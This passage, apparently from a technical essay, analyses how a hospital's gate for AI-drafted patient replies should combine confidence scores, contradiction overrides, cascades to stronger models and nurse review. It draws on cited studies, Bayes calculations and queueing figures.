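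Multiplying the scores exposes the fault, but it also penalises long drafts. Fifty claims scored at 0.97 give a product of 0.22, which would be the chance that all of them are right if the scores were calibrated and the errors independent. But errors tend to occur together. For example, a draft based on the wrong patient's record gets many claims wrong at once, so the product usually overstates the risk that a draft contains an error.

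The product of the steps' confidence scores can also be reasonable for the whole answer without showing a reviewer which step to distrust. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a wrong answer with ten steps, each with a confidence of 80%. The product is about 11%, even though no single step has a low score. The minimum would be 11% only if the weakest step scored 11%, so training a model on the minimum pushes it to give its weakest step a low score.

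*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on long factual answers from five models. Averaging performed best overall, and taking the minimum instead reduced the correlation between score and accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. But the study measured accuracy as the share of claims that were correct, which is itself an average, so the test favoured averaging. A hospital needs to know whether any critical claim is wrong, and Bouchard and colleagues note that the minimum may be preferable in high-risk uses.

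A claim can score 0.05 because the record contradicts it or because the record never mentions it. Taking the minimum score treats both cases alike, but the override rule applies only when the record contradicts the claim.

A weighted sum can sometimes give each check a veto without a separate rule. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example in which three checks each score from 0 to 1 and their sum must reach 2.5. If one check scores 0, the sum cannot exceed 2, so the output fails. If the scores of n claims are averaged instead, a single 0 limits the average to 1 − 1/n, so a cutoff of 0.95 preserves the veto only in drafts with fewer than 20 claims. A hospital using such an average could therefore lose the veto just because its model started writing longer replies.

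The paper allows weighted sums for choosing among options that have already passed every required check. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industry, also applies required checks first. Advice that fails one receives no overall score, so good marks elsewhere cannot compensate for the failure.

### A robot gate with fixed ceilings

Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, built a gate that checks for individual faults before it looks at a combined score. A household robot receives an instruction, and a language model rates three risks from 0 to 1: that the instruction is ambiguous (a), that it names something that does not exist (h), and that it conflicts with the map of the home (c), for example by asking for the refrigerator in the bedroom. The combined risk is

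R = 0.30a + 0.40h + 0.30c.

The gate first applies fixed ceilings. It refuses the instruction if h exceeds 0.80 or c exceeds 0.85, and asks for clarification if a exceeds 0.40. Otherwise, the robot carries out the instruction if R is at most 0.30, asks for clarification if R is between 0.30 and 0.70, and refuses if R is higher.

The paper's example is an instruction with h = 0.9 and no other risk. Its combined risk, R, is only 0.36, so without the ceiling the robot would ask for clarification about an object that isn't there. The weights allow a worse mistake when an instruction flatly contradicts the map but has no other fault. In that case c is 1 and R is exactly 0.30, so the robot would carry it out.

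Sobczak and colleagues compared the gate with other planners on 206 instructions, using GPT-5.4-mini throughout. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| System | Chose to execute, of 95 valid instructions | Chose the right action, of 111 faulty instructions | Refused, of 30 conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate with ceilings | 75 | 98 | 29 |
| Simple language-model planner | 90 | 85 | 26 |
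| Planner with tools for searching the map | 82 | 87 | 26 |

The gate refused three more conflicting instructions than either planner. Compared with the simple planner, it handled 13 more faulty instructions correctly but held back 15 more valid ones, so its overall accuracy was slightly lower (84.0% against 85.0%). It produced a fully correct plan for 43% of the valid multi-step instructions, against 80% for the simple planner.

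Whether the gate is better depends on how much worse it is to act on a faulty instruction than to delay a valid one. The researchers did not test the gate without the ceilings, so the experiment can't show how much the ceilings contributed.

### How a disagreement changes the odds

Suppose two yes-or-no checks of the same fact are each right 99% of the time and make independent errors. Both are wrong in one case in 10,000, so an answer they agree on is almost certainly right. They disagree in about 2% of cases. Exactly one of them is then wrong, and because they are equally accurate, the first check's answer is now only 50% likely to be right, down from 99% before the second check.

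Models often share errors (see the previous section), which makes their agreement less reassuring. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models share more errors than inaccurate ones, so the problem may grow as models improve.

Shared errors weaken the evidence from disagreement less than the evidence from agreement. They make disagreements between two equally accurate checks rarer, but each check is still wrong in half of those disagreements. A gate can therefore treat a contradiction as a reason to escalate without treating the absence of one as proof that the draft is safe.

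A weaker second check is less informative. If it is right only 80% of the time, the two checks disagree in 20.6% of cases, and the better one is wrong in about 4% of those. If the weaker check also repeats 60% of the better one's errors, that error rate falls to 2%. Both rates are still above the 1.4% limit for accepting advice about medicines, so the gate would have to send every disagreement, about a fifth of all drafts, to a nurse.

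A second check can take little compute. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. This takes one pass through the second model, which doesn't have to generate its own answer.

The first model's own confidence is a poor substitute, because models do not reliably lower it when the evidence conflicts. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, asked GPT-4.1-nano to decide whether invented patients had Alzheimer's-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. Its confidence averaged 81% with clear evidence, 77% with conflicting evidence and 71% with missing evidence. When moderate evidence for Alzheimer's-type decline came with conflicting signs, the model was right in only four of nine trials, but its confidence averaged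 73%. The model is small and the nine trials covered only three patients. In the radiology tests by Wind and colleagues, confidence still averaged 97.3% with the distracting or conflicting sentence.

### When a high score could outweigh a flag

Bayes' rule gives the exact effect of a flag. Let s be the detector's sensitivity, the share of wrong drafts it flags, and let f be its false alarm rate, the share of correct drafts it flags. If p is the chance of error before the check, a flag multiplies the odds of error, p / (1 − p), by s / f. Escalation is justified when

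(s / f) · p / (1 − p) > t / (1 − t),

where t is the highest chance of error at which the gate would accept a draft.

Suppose the detector flags 80% of wrong drafts and 5% of correct ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of error by 16. The dizziness draft had a trust estimate of 0.97, so the flag raises its chance of error from 3% to 33%. If a draft's chance of error was 1%, a flag would raise it to 14%.

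At 33%, abstaining would be the better choice under the earlier calculation, because the threshold for abstaining was 30%. But that calculation was based on a nurse missing 30% of errors. If she sees the two conflicting doses side by side and misses only 10%, the threshold rises to 90%, and escalating is the better choice.

With t at 1.4%, a flag justifies escalation whenever the initial chance of error exceeds about 0.09%. To release a flagged draft because of its high score, the hospital would need evidence that drafts with such scores are wrong less than 0.09% of the time. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to check about 3,300 of them, even if it found no errors. If the gate accepts 40 medicine drafts a day, and all of them score high enough to count, collecting that many would take 83 days.

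The best argument for ignoring the score in the strictest class is that, although a score could in principle be high enough to outweigh a contradiction, a hospital will rarely have enough data to trust a score that high. The amount of data needed grows with the harm. If the harm from an error is set at 10,000 instead of 1,000, the hospital needs about 33,500 drafts without an error.

The rule also produces many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 drafts are wrong, the detector flags 80 of them and 495 correct drafts, so 86% of its 575 flags are false. Reviewing the flagged drafts costs 5,750, at 10 each. A nurse who misses 30% of errors would catch 56 of the 80, preventing a loss of 56,000. The rule therefore saves more than it costs in the medicines class, and would do so as long as an error costs more than about 103.

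The table shows how the result depends on the detector, with t at 1.4%. The last two columns again assume that 1% of drafts are wrong.

| Sensitivity | False alarm rate | A flag justifies escalation if the initial chance of error exceeds | Error-free drafts needed to show a lower chance | Flags per 10,000 drafts | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0.02% | 16,500 | 179 | 55% |
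| 80% | 5% | 0.09% | 3,300 | 575 | 86% |
| 30% | 5% | 0.24% | 1,240 | 525 | 94% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.36% | 830 | 2,060 | 96% |

Sensitivity here means the share of wrong drafts that the detector flags. A detector could find nearly every contradiction and still flag few wrong drafts, because many errors contradict nothing in the record. The hospital also has to measure both rates on high-scoring drafts, since the override rule changes the outcome only for those. Errors in these drafts may differ from other errors, for example because they more often repeat a mistake in the record.

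### Folding the contradiction into one score

The main alternative to the override rule is a single probability that takes the contradiction into account. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Oehri, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, UniCR. Like the learned predictor of correctness described earlier, UniCR combines several signals into one probability, but its signals include contradictions with retrieved documents. It answers only if the probability is above a cutoff.

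A system can include contradictions in a combined score that estimates the probability that an output is correct, and accept the output if that probability is above a threshold. If the probability is calibrated and all errors are equally serious, this is Chow's rule, and no other use of the same probability has a lower expected loss. A separate override could then only add unnecessary reviews. The combined score can also be trained to give more weight to a disagreement about a dose than to one about a clinic's name, whereas a simple override treats them alike.

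It also uses the information in a clean result, which the override rule ignores. With the detector above, a draft's chance of error falls from 3% to 0.65% if the detector raises no flag. The gate could then accept the draft instead of sending it to a nurse. It could accept any unflagged draft whose initial chance of error was at most 6.4%. A hospital short of nurses might avoid more reviews this way than the false alarms add, provided that the detector's misses are as rare as the hospital believes.

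Oehri and colleagues report that UniCR had 18–35% less calibration error than a standard correction of token probabilities, and that contradictory evidence was one of the main reasons it abstained. However, the paper contains placeholder e-mail addresses and unfilled template text, so its results deserve little weight, but the argument from Chow's rule doesn't depend on them.

The argument depends on the scores being calibrated among the flagged drafts, which an overall test cannot establish. Suppose all 10,000 drafts in the earlier example score 0.99. The scores are calibrated overall, because 1% of the drafts are wrong. But 14% of the flagged drafts are wrong, compared with 0.2% of the others. A good combined score would separate the two groups, but learning how much weight to give a flag requires examples of flagged errors, which are rarest in the classes where mistakes do the most harm.

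With good data, the override and the combined score lead to the same decisions. If the error rate for flagged drafts about medicines is always above 1.4%, a calibrated score will send all of them to a nurse, as the override does. The override is a safeguard for hospitals that cannot yet show that their combined score is calibrated for flagged drafts. These hospitals can still use a combined score for unflagged drafts.

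### Looking for a third source

A gate can also try to resolve the conflict before escalating to a person. For example, if the patient's message and her medication list disagree, the hospital might check the pharmacy's record.

In *Controlled Acquisition and Abstention in Three-Channel Score Conflicts*, Geng (2026) tested this idea on artificial data. Three scores, standing for audio, video and text, each pointed to one of two answers, and some of them were corrupted. The system first received two scores. If they disagreed or either was weak, it requested the third, which carried a penalty. It answered if at least two strong scores agreed, and otherwise abstained.

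Requesting the third score only when necessary led to exactly the same decisions as always requesting it, with 36% fewer requests, because a third score cannot change the decision when two strong scores already agree. A hospital with a similar rule could skip the pharmacy lookup whenever two good sources agree, although it would miss any error that both share.

The system also did better than a majority vote of all three scores, with an average reward of 0.481 against 0.252. But Geng rewarded abstention in one kind of ambiguous case and penalised it in another, even though no method could do better than chance in either. If every abstention counted as wrong, the majority vote did better. The result therefore depends on how much an abstention is worth, as do the hospital's thresholds. The ambiguous cases also show that some conflicts remain unresolved even with all the evidence, and a hospital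 has to escalate those.

A third source saves money only if it rarely clears a wrong draft. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pharmacy lookup costs 1, correctly clears 70% of the 495 false alarms, and wrongly clears 5% of the 80 flagged errors. The lookups reduce the cost of handling the 575 flags from 5,750 to about 2,820. But they also release four wrong drafts. A nurse would have caught 2.8 of these on average, and missing those errors costs 2,800, which cancels nearly all the savings.

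Lookups also take time, so they suit a question about a repeat prescription better than a message from a patient with swollen lips, who needs a nurse regardless of what is in the pharmacy's record.

### Blocking the output

Some gates withhold a contradicted output without sending it to anyone. *TRACE* (Kumar, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the delivery company DoorDash uses to fill gaps in its product catalogue. One AI agent proposes a detail, such as a battery type, and a second agent checks it against the evidence. The system has processed 31 million products.

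The system blocks a proposed value if the evidence contradicts or doesn't support it. It sends the value to a person if the sources are ambiguous or conflict with each other. It publishes values that are plausible but not directly confirmed. It also blocks every value with a confidence score below a cutoff, so a person sees a conflict only if the first agent was fairly confident.

Blocking a contradictory output makes sense for most of a product catalogue because a missing battery type does little harm and nobody is waiting for an answer. Allergens are an exception within the catalogue, because a missing warning could be dangerous. Blocking also would not suit a dizzy patient, who needs a reply.

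TRACE's history also shows why a check should distinguish between kinds of failure. The second agent originally could only pass or fail a value. When Kumar and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers, they found that in 87.8% of the disagreements, the agent had rejected a value that the reviewers considered correct. The company then separated contradicted values from unconfirmed and disputed ones. In a later test on electronics and home improvement products, 97.4% of the proposed values were ready to publish, so at most 2.6% needed a person. That test relied on the agent's own verdicts, so it measures the workload better than the accuracy.

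### When disagreement marks a hard case

An override rule can waste reviewers' time if disagreement reflects the difficulty of a case rather than an error in the final output. Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, found signs of this in PROBE, a system that diagnoses Wi-Fi faults from recordings of network traffic.

PROBE runs Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each recording and uses Llama 3.3 70B for a second opinion. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, then compares the proposed diagnoses with the recording and produces the final one. A separate score measures how sound the evidence is and how far the runs and models agree. The system is meant to accept a diagnosis that scores at least 0.70. An override rule escalates the case regardless of the score if most runs disagree with the final diagnosis.

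All 104 test cases contained a confirmed fault, but the majority verdict missed it in 52, usually because the runs tended towards cautious conclusions. In each of those 52 cases, at least one proposed diagnosis had identified the fault, and the final model could recover it by checking the recording. The final model's diagnosis was right in 96 of 100 cases.

Henry and colleagues did not test the override separately, but these figures suggest that it would have escalated about half the cases, nearly all of them correctly diagnosed. A check that is right half the time gives no information about whether a diagnosis is correct, so a disagreement would leave the chance of error at about 4%.

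The agreement score did no better, with an AUROC of 0.41 for predicting whether the final diagnosis was correct. That is slightly worse than chance, though four errors are too few for a reliable estimate. No case scored above 0.625, so a cutoff of 0.70 would have sent every case to a person. Henry and colleagues conclude that low agreement marks recordings with ambiguous evidence, which people might study to improve the system.

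*When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in price forecasts. A panel of AI advisers had an average error of 21.1 percentage points when its members disagreed most and 10.3 when they disagreed least. A simple forecast that prices would not change had almost the same errors, 21.2 and 9.9 points. The advisers disagreed more when prices were about to move further, but their skill relative to the simple forecast stayed about the same.

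A hard case can still be a good reason for a gate to escalate, because the chance of error matters whatever its cause. But escalation helps only if the reviewer does better than the system. A nurse who can call the patient can get information the model lacks, but a forecaster with the same price history as the AI advisers may be no more accurate than they are.

### Trivial conflicts, weak sources and overload

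Many apparent contradictions are trivial. Checking units and dates removes some of them, and TRACE converts variants such as "60 Hz" and "60Hz" to a common form before comparing them. The hospital can also limit the override to claims that could change what the patient does.

Such filters can be very effective, but they can also discard real warnings. If a filter reduced false alarms from 5% to 1% without missing any more errors, it would cut the flags per 10,000 drafts from 575 to 179. But if it also reduced sensitivity from 80% to 60%, it would save 4,160 in review costs and let through 20 more wrong drafts. A nurse reviewing those drafts would have caught 14 of them, so the filter would cost 14,000 in additional harm. A hospital should therefore test a filter on known errors as well as on false alarms.

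A source may also be too unreliable to justify an override. If a fifth of the medication lists are out of date, many conflicts will result from old lists rather than wrong drafts. A very poor check can even mislead. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared a small model with compressed copies of itself to see whether disagreement predicted errors. With a severely compressed copy, one measure of disagreement had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance, because the nearly random copy disagreed most with the original's most confident answers.

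The hospital can measure s and f separately for each source. A conflict with the pharmacy's record might justify an override, while a conflict with an old medication list might only lower the trust estimate. But if the draft relies on the old list, the list's weakness is a reason to doubt the draft.

Even a useful detector can overwhelm reviewers with false flags. If it ran on all 1,000 of the hospital's daily messages, a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 50 false flags a day, which would take two and a half hours to review at three minutes each. Restricting the override to the 100 messages about medicines would cut this to about five false flags and 15 minutes. The hospital could still check every message for conflicts about doses, allergies and urgent symptoms, to keep some protection against misclassified drafts.

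Reviewers who see too many false alarms may also start to miss real errors. But even if a nurse misses 70% of errors, which puts the escalation threshold at 3.3%, a flag would justify escalating any draft with an initial chance of error above about 0.2%. The rule still works fairly well when reviewers are tired, although it then prevents less than half as much harm.

### Where the rule applies

A contradiction should override a high score only in classes of output where a single error does severe harm and a reviewer can settle the conflict. Within those classes, it should do so only if that kind of conflict raises the chance of error above the acceptance threshold even in the highest-scoring drafts. A contradiction between two doses probably meets these conditions, but a disagreement about the name of a clinic does not.

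For practical information, the hospital accepts drafts whose chance of error is below 10%. A draft whose chance of error was below 0.7% before the same detector flagged it still meets that threshold afterwards. The hospital needs only about 430 error-free drafts to show that a group's error rate is below 0.7%, so a high score can reasonably outweigh a flag. When it doesn't, abstaining is still preferable to a review.

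The hospital can also test whether it still needs the override. Nurses review every flagged draft anyway, so they can record which ones were wrong. If 209 high-scoring drafts with the same kind of conflict contain no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate for that kind is below 1.4%, and can then rely on the score for such drafts. With two high-scoring flags a day, this takes about 15 weeks. Justifying the score in advance would require checking 3,300 drafts, whereas here the override continues to protect patients during the test.

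## What happens to an escalated case

When the gate holds back the draft reply about dizziness, the patient still has no answer. Escalation helps her only if the case reaches someone who can settle the question, with the evidence they need, before she takes her next tablet.

### Where cases go

The hospital has four main destinations for an escalated case.

| Destination | Suitable cases | Hospital example | Deadline |
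|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Doubtful drafts where the record holds all the evidence | A long question about preparing for a scan | Minutes |
| General reviewer | Conflicts that someone can settle by phoning the patient or reading her record | The draft with the wrong dose | One hour |
| Specialist | Questions that general reviewers often get wrong | Taking two medicines together | The same day |
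| Emergency service | Signs of immediate danger | A rash with swollen lips | At once |

Where an escalated case should go depends on what is missing. A more capable model cannot tell which strength is printed on the dizzy patient's medication box, so trying one would only delay the nurse's call.

A patient with swollen lips should not wait in any queue. The gate can immediately alert a nurse to phone her and send her a message telling her to call an ambulance. Clinicians approve this message in advance and the model writes none of it, so nobody has to check a draft before it is sent.

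### What travels with the case

A bare flag would leave the nurse to repeat the gate's work. For the dizziness draft, the handover should contain:

- the patient's message in her own words, and the draft, clearly marked as unsent
- the reason for escalating, which is that the draft and the message give different doses
- both doses, with the source and date of each
- anything the system has already tried, such as asking the patient what is printed on the box
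- the deadline, and the name of the person who takes over if the nurse misses it.

The hospital might leave out the trust estimate. In this case, a busy nurse who saw 0.97 could conclude that the draft is probably fine.

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, tested a system that reads reports of spinal scans and estimates the probability that a patient has a given disorder. When the system is unsure, it passes the case to a person, along with the best argument that the disorder is present and the best argument that it is absent.

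In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers judged the 30 test cases on which the system was least certain. Participants answered each case first, and if they disagreed with the system, they saw its reasons and could change their answer. Every participant became more accurate with this guidance, and on average they did better than the system alone. Whether they changed their answers depended on whether the system was right, so they were not simply deferring to it.

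None of the participants specialised in spinal disorders, so the guidance may help experts less. The study also had no group that was told only that the system disagreed, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. If a participant and the system made the same mistake, the participant moved on without seeing any reasons.

### Trying a stronger model first

A cascade tries a cheap model first, then a stronger one, and finally a person. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built one from two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. It works as follows:

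1. The small model answers the question.
2. One of the models judges whether the answer is correct, and the system turns the probability it gives to "yes" into a calibrated trust estimate, using 100 labelled examples.
3. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise the large model writes a new one.
4. If the estimate for either model's answer is itself too uncertain, the case goes to a person.

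Having the large model judge an answer is much cheaper than having it write one. Fanconi and van der Schaar calculate cost by adding the number of tokens a model reads to five times the number it writes, then multiplying the sum by the model's size. For a large model of size 8, a question of 200 tokens and an answer of 300, writing the answer costs 8 × (200 + 5 × 300) = 13,600. Reading the question and answer and replying with one token costs 8 × (500 + 5) = 4,040.

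The cascade's benefit depended heavily on the subject. Compared with using the large model for everything, the cascade with the large model as judge gained 118% more accuracy per unit of extra computing on easy school science questions and 38% more on harder ones. On two sets of medical exam questions the differences were +6% and −4%, with standard errors of more than 9 points, so there was no detectable benefit. The trust estimates were less useful on the medical questions, and a cascade cannot save money if it escalates the wrong questions.

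In a second test, the system adjusted its thresholds as it received correct answers from the simulated person. Over 1,000 questions, its weighted total of errors, computing and handovers was lower than for either model alone on three of the four sets, with no clear gain on the other medical set. The simulated person was always right, and a handover counted only a tenth as much as an error. Both models are also far weaker than current ones.

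Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, gives a formula for when to hand a finished answer to a stronger model. The first model should do so when its chance of being right is below

q − γ / L,

where q is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ is the cost of the handover and L is the loss from an error. This is the earlier rule for a nurse who decides afresh, applied to a model. If the stronger model is right 98% of the time, a handover costs 1 and an error costs 1,000, the threshold is 97.9%.

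Shaikh assumes that q is the same for every case. Because models share errors, the hospital should instead measure q on drafts that the first model was unsure about. If the stronger model is right on only 90% of those, the threshold falls to 89.9%.

The formula also has a term for escalating before the answer is finished, which avoids generating the rest. In a test on programming problems with two small Qwen models, escalating early gave better results than waiting for a complete answer, using the same amount of compute.

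### Tiers between the model and the clinician

In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) argue that hospitals should not send cases straight from a mid-priced model to clinicians, because the model's false alarms would overwhelm them. They propose that cheap models sort the messages, mid-priced models look for problems, and the best models judge the doubtful cases. Clinicians would see only cases that remained unresolved or were high-risk. They present no trial data for this proposal.

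Whether an extra tier helps depends on how often it clears a wrong draft. For advice about medicines, the earlier 1.4% limit on accepted drafts also applies to drafts this tier clears. That limit doesn't account for the tier's computing costs.

A stronger model can also help without being allowed to clear cases. It could summarise the conflict for the nurse or move urgent cases to the front of her queue.

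*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a medical system in which one AI agent can send a case up a tier by flagging it, even if the other agents see no problem. The higher tier can reject the case and return it with feedback. A hospital that allows returns should keep the original deadline, or a case could pass back and forth while the patient waits.

### Escalating where a person does better

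Most gates escalate the cases where the machine's confidence is lowest, which can be a mistake if people find the same cases hard. An approach called learning to defer instead compares the machine's expected performance on a case with that of the person who would take over.

Suppose a hospital receives 200 doubtful messages of two kinds, and its nurses have time to answer only 100 of them from scratch. (These figures are invented.)

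| Kind of message | Drafts wrong, out of 100 | Nurses' replies wrong, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 10 | 2 |
| Rare interactions between medicines | 15 | 18 |

With no escalation, 25 of the 200 replies are wrong. A gate that escalates the least certain drafts sends the nurses the questions about interactions, and errors rise to 28. If the gate sends them the questions about side effects instead, errors fall to 17. The questions about interactions should go to a pharmacist, or stay with the model if no pharmacist is available.

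Madras, Pitassi and Zemel set out the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). The developer needs past cases with both the correct answer and the person's own answer. Training then minimises

Σ [(1 − s)·ℓ(machine) + s·(ℓ(person) + c)],

where s is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it doesn't, ℓ is the loss from each one's answer, and c is the cost of the person's time. Because the system learns to answer and to defer together, the machine can concentrate on the cases that people get wrong.

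The choice between 0 and 1 is hard to train directly, because a small change in the model usually doesn't change the choice. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) replaces the loss with a smoother one that still leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

Strong and colleagues note that Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) improved the accuracy and efficiency of medical diagnosis by deferring selected cases to clinicians. But a hospital may struggle to collect enough answers from its own nurses, and what the system learns about one nurse may not apply to another. A simpler version would measure the nurses' error rate for each kind of message and use those rates to decide where to send it.

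### How much review a target requires

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure an AI system together with the people who review its work. They use a method called READY, developed mainly at the company Scale AI, to work out how many cases must go to a person for the combined results to reach a chosen level of accuracy.

The study tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases. In each case, an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate" (too little data, or medically ambiguous), and states its confidence. The gate accepts the answer if the confidence reaches a cutoff and otherwise sends it to a reviewer.

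The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·v,

where c is coverage, a is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and v is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. No reviewers took part in the experiment. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that v is 90%.

They used half of the cases to choose each system's cutoff, picking the one that required the least review while reaching the target plus a five-point safety margin. They then froze the cutoff and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability was at or above the target. Across all 16 systems and 31 targets, 95% of the chosen cutoffs qualified with the margin and only 46% without it.

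For a target of 76%, two systems with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of review:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, first half of the cases | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| AUROC of stated confidence, first half | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Cases sent to review, second half | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accepted answers that were correct, second half | about 84% | about 78% |
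| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lower bound on reliability | 82.6% | 79.7% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence did this (correlation −0.12), so a hospital can't predict its review load from a model's accuracy alone.

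The two systems were equally accurate only on the first half of the cases. The results for each verdict imply that, without review, Sonnet 5 was right on about 75% of the second half and GPT-5.4 on about 69%. This gap explains some of Sonnet 5's higher reliability, but not the difference in review, because the cutoffs were already fixed.

The 76% target could have been met with less review than 29.6% or 39.2% of cases. Both systems overshot it by several points, partly because of the margin and partly because a cutoff can only fall between confidence values that a system states. A more permissive cutoff for Sonnet 5, chosen for a target of 71%, sent only 12% of cases to review and still had a lower bound of 78.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different confidence values, and no cutoff short of reviewing every case met the 76% target with the margin. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, 10.9%,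 but did not qualify because its lower bound was 72.5%.

The review load rose further under a standard that counts a correct answer as a failure if the agent made a serious mistake in reaching it. In the paper's results, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 both qualified by this standard at the 76% target, with 41.6% and 46.9% of cases reviewed, respectively, although the paper's text describes them as undeployable.

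### Reviewing every indeterminate answer

Chatrath and colleagues also tested an override rule that sends every indeterminate answer to a reviewer, however confident the agent is. On average, it sent slightly fewer cases to review than the cutoff alone, 48.9% against 53.0%. They had expected the rule to waste reviewers' time, because "indeterminate" is sometimes the right answer.

The rule worked because only 49% of the indeterminate answers were correct, compared with 76% of the yes and no answers. Sending the indeterminate answers to review allowed a lower confidence cutoff for the rest.

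The override rule's advantage varied between systems. In a comparison of the least review each method needed to reach 80% reliability, the override rule needed more for 10 of the 16 systems, although it needed 2.2 points less on average. At 85% reliability, it needed more for 6 of 15 systems, but 5.2 points less on average.

The rule also sets a minimum review load, because every indeterminate answer goes to a reviewer whatever the cutoff. If a later model became good at recognising when the evidence is insufficient, the hospital would still pay for reviews it no longer needed. The result may also be too favourable, since the study assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time on indeterminate cases too. If the data are missing from the record, a reviewer who sees only that record may do no better than the agent.

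### How much depends on the reviewers

The assumed accuracy of 90% matters as much as the choice of model. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis with other values. The table shows the share of cases sent to review for the 76% target.

| Reviewed cases that end up correct | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Systems that must send every case to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 9 of 16 |
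| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 2 of 16 |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 1 of 16 |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 1 of 16 |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | None |

The two systems need almost the same amount of review when reviewers are perfect, but GPT-5.4 needs 27 percentage points more when reviewers are right 80% of the time. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, the whole arrangement can be at most 90% reliable unless the accepted answers are more accurate than that, which never happened in these tests. It therefore could not reach the 98% or 99% that the hospital wants for advice about medicines.

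Real reviewers often fall short. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 analysis of 106 studies, cited by Chatrath and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, described at the start, had a miss rate of roughly 70%.

That miss rate gives a rough estimate of how over-reliance could affect the audit cases. The published results imply that about 45% of the answers each system escalated were wrong. If reviewers missed 70% of those errors and changed no correct answers, about 68% of the reviewed cases would be correct. With the cutoffs chosen above, Sonnet 5 needs at least 67.7% of reviewed cases to be correct and GPT-5.4 needs 80.5%, so Sonnet 5 would barely qualify and GPT-5.4 would not. The miss rate may not carry over, because auditing a record differs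 from answering a patient, but a hospital that assumes 90% accuracy after review without measuring it could be badly wrong.

Zabolotnii and colleagues point to research in which patients and clinicians overestimated confident, well-written AI answers. To guard against this, the nurse could read the message and note her own advice before she sees the draft, as participants did in the pilot by Strong and colleagues. This takes longer because she does the whole task herself, so the hospital might reserve it for the strictest class.

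Reviewers also need enough time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, argues that human review is not enough if clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, have too little time to question the outputs or receive too many of them. A hospital can formally meet a legal duty of oversight while its reviewers approve almost everything.

### When the queue is too long

A nurse who averages three minutes per message can review 20 an hour, but the hospital can't safely send her that many. Messages arrive irregularly and some reviews take longer than others, so delays build up well before she is fully occupied.

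In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random at an average rate λ, review times vary randomly around an average, and one reviewer who can complete μ cases an hour takes them in order. The average time from a case's arrival to its completion is 1 / (μ − λ) hours, and the share that takes more than an hour is e^−(μ − λ). With μ = 20:

| Cases per hour | Nurse's time in use | Average time to completion | Cases that miss a one-hour deadline |
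|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes | 0.7% |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour | 37% |
| 20 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually nearly all |

When the load rises from 15 cases an hour to 18, missed deadlines become 20 times as common, even though the nurse still appears to have time to spare. A small change to the gate, such as a new contradiction check, could add those three cases an hour.

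If three of the 18 cases each hour are urgent, taking them first cuts their average time from 30 minutes to about 6 and raises the average for the other 15 to about 35. This only works if the gate classifies urgency correctly, and it does not increase the number of cases the nurse can handle.

Now suppose the gate escalates 24 medicines drafts an hour. The backlog grows by four an hour and reaches 32 by the end of an eight-hour shift, which is more than an hour and a half of work. The hospital records a case in that backlog as escalated, but for the patient it is the same as an abstention, except that she may still be expecting a reply.

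To return to 15 cases an hour, the hospital has to handle nine cases some other way. Suppose it picks the nine least likely to be wrong, each with a 2% chance of error. The table uses the earlier costs for the medicines class, with a nurse who misses 30% of errors and whose time costs 200 an hour.

| What happens to the nine drafts | Staff cost per hour | Expected harm per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
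| A nurse on other duties reviews them | 90 | 54 | 144 |
| The hospital adds a second nurse for the whole hour | 200 | 54 | 254 |
| The gate accepts them | 0 | 180 | 180 |
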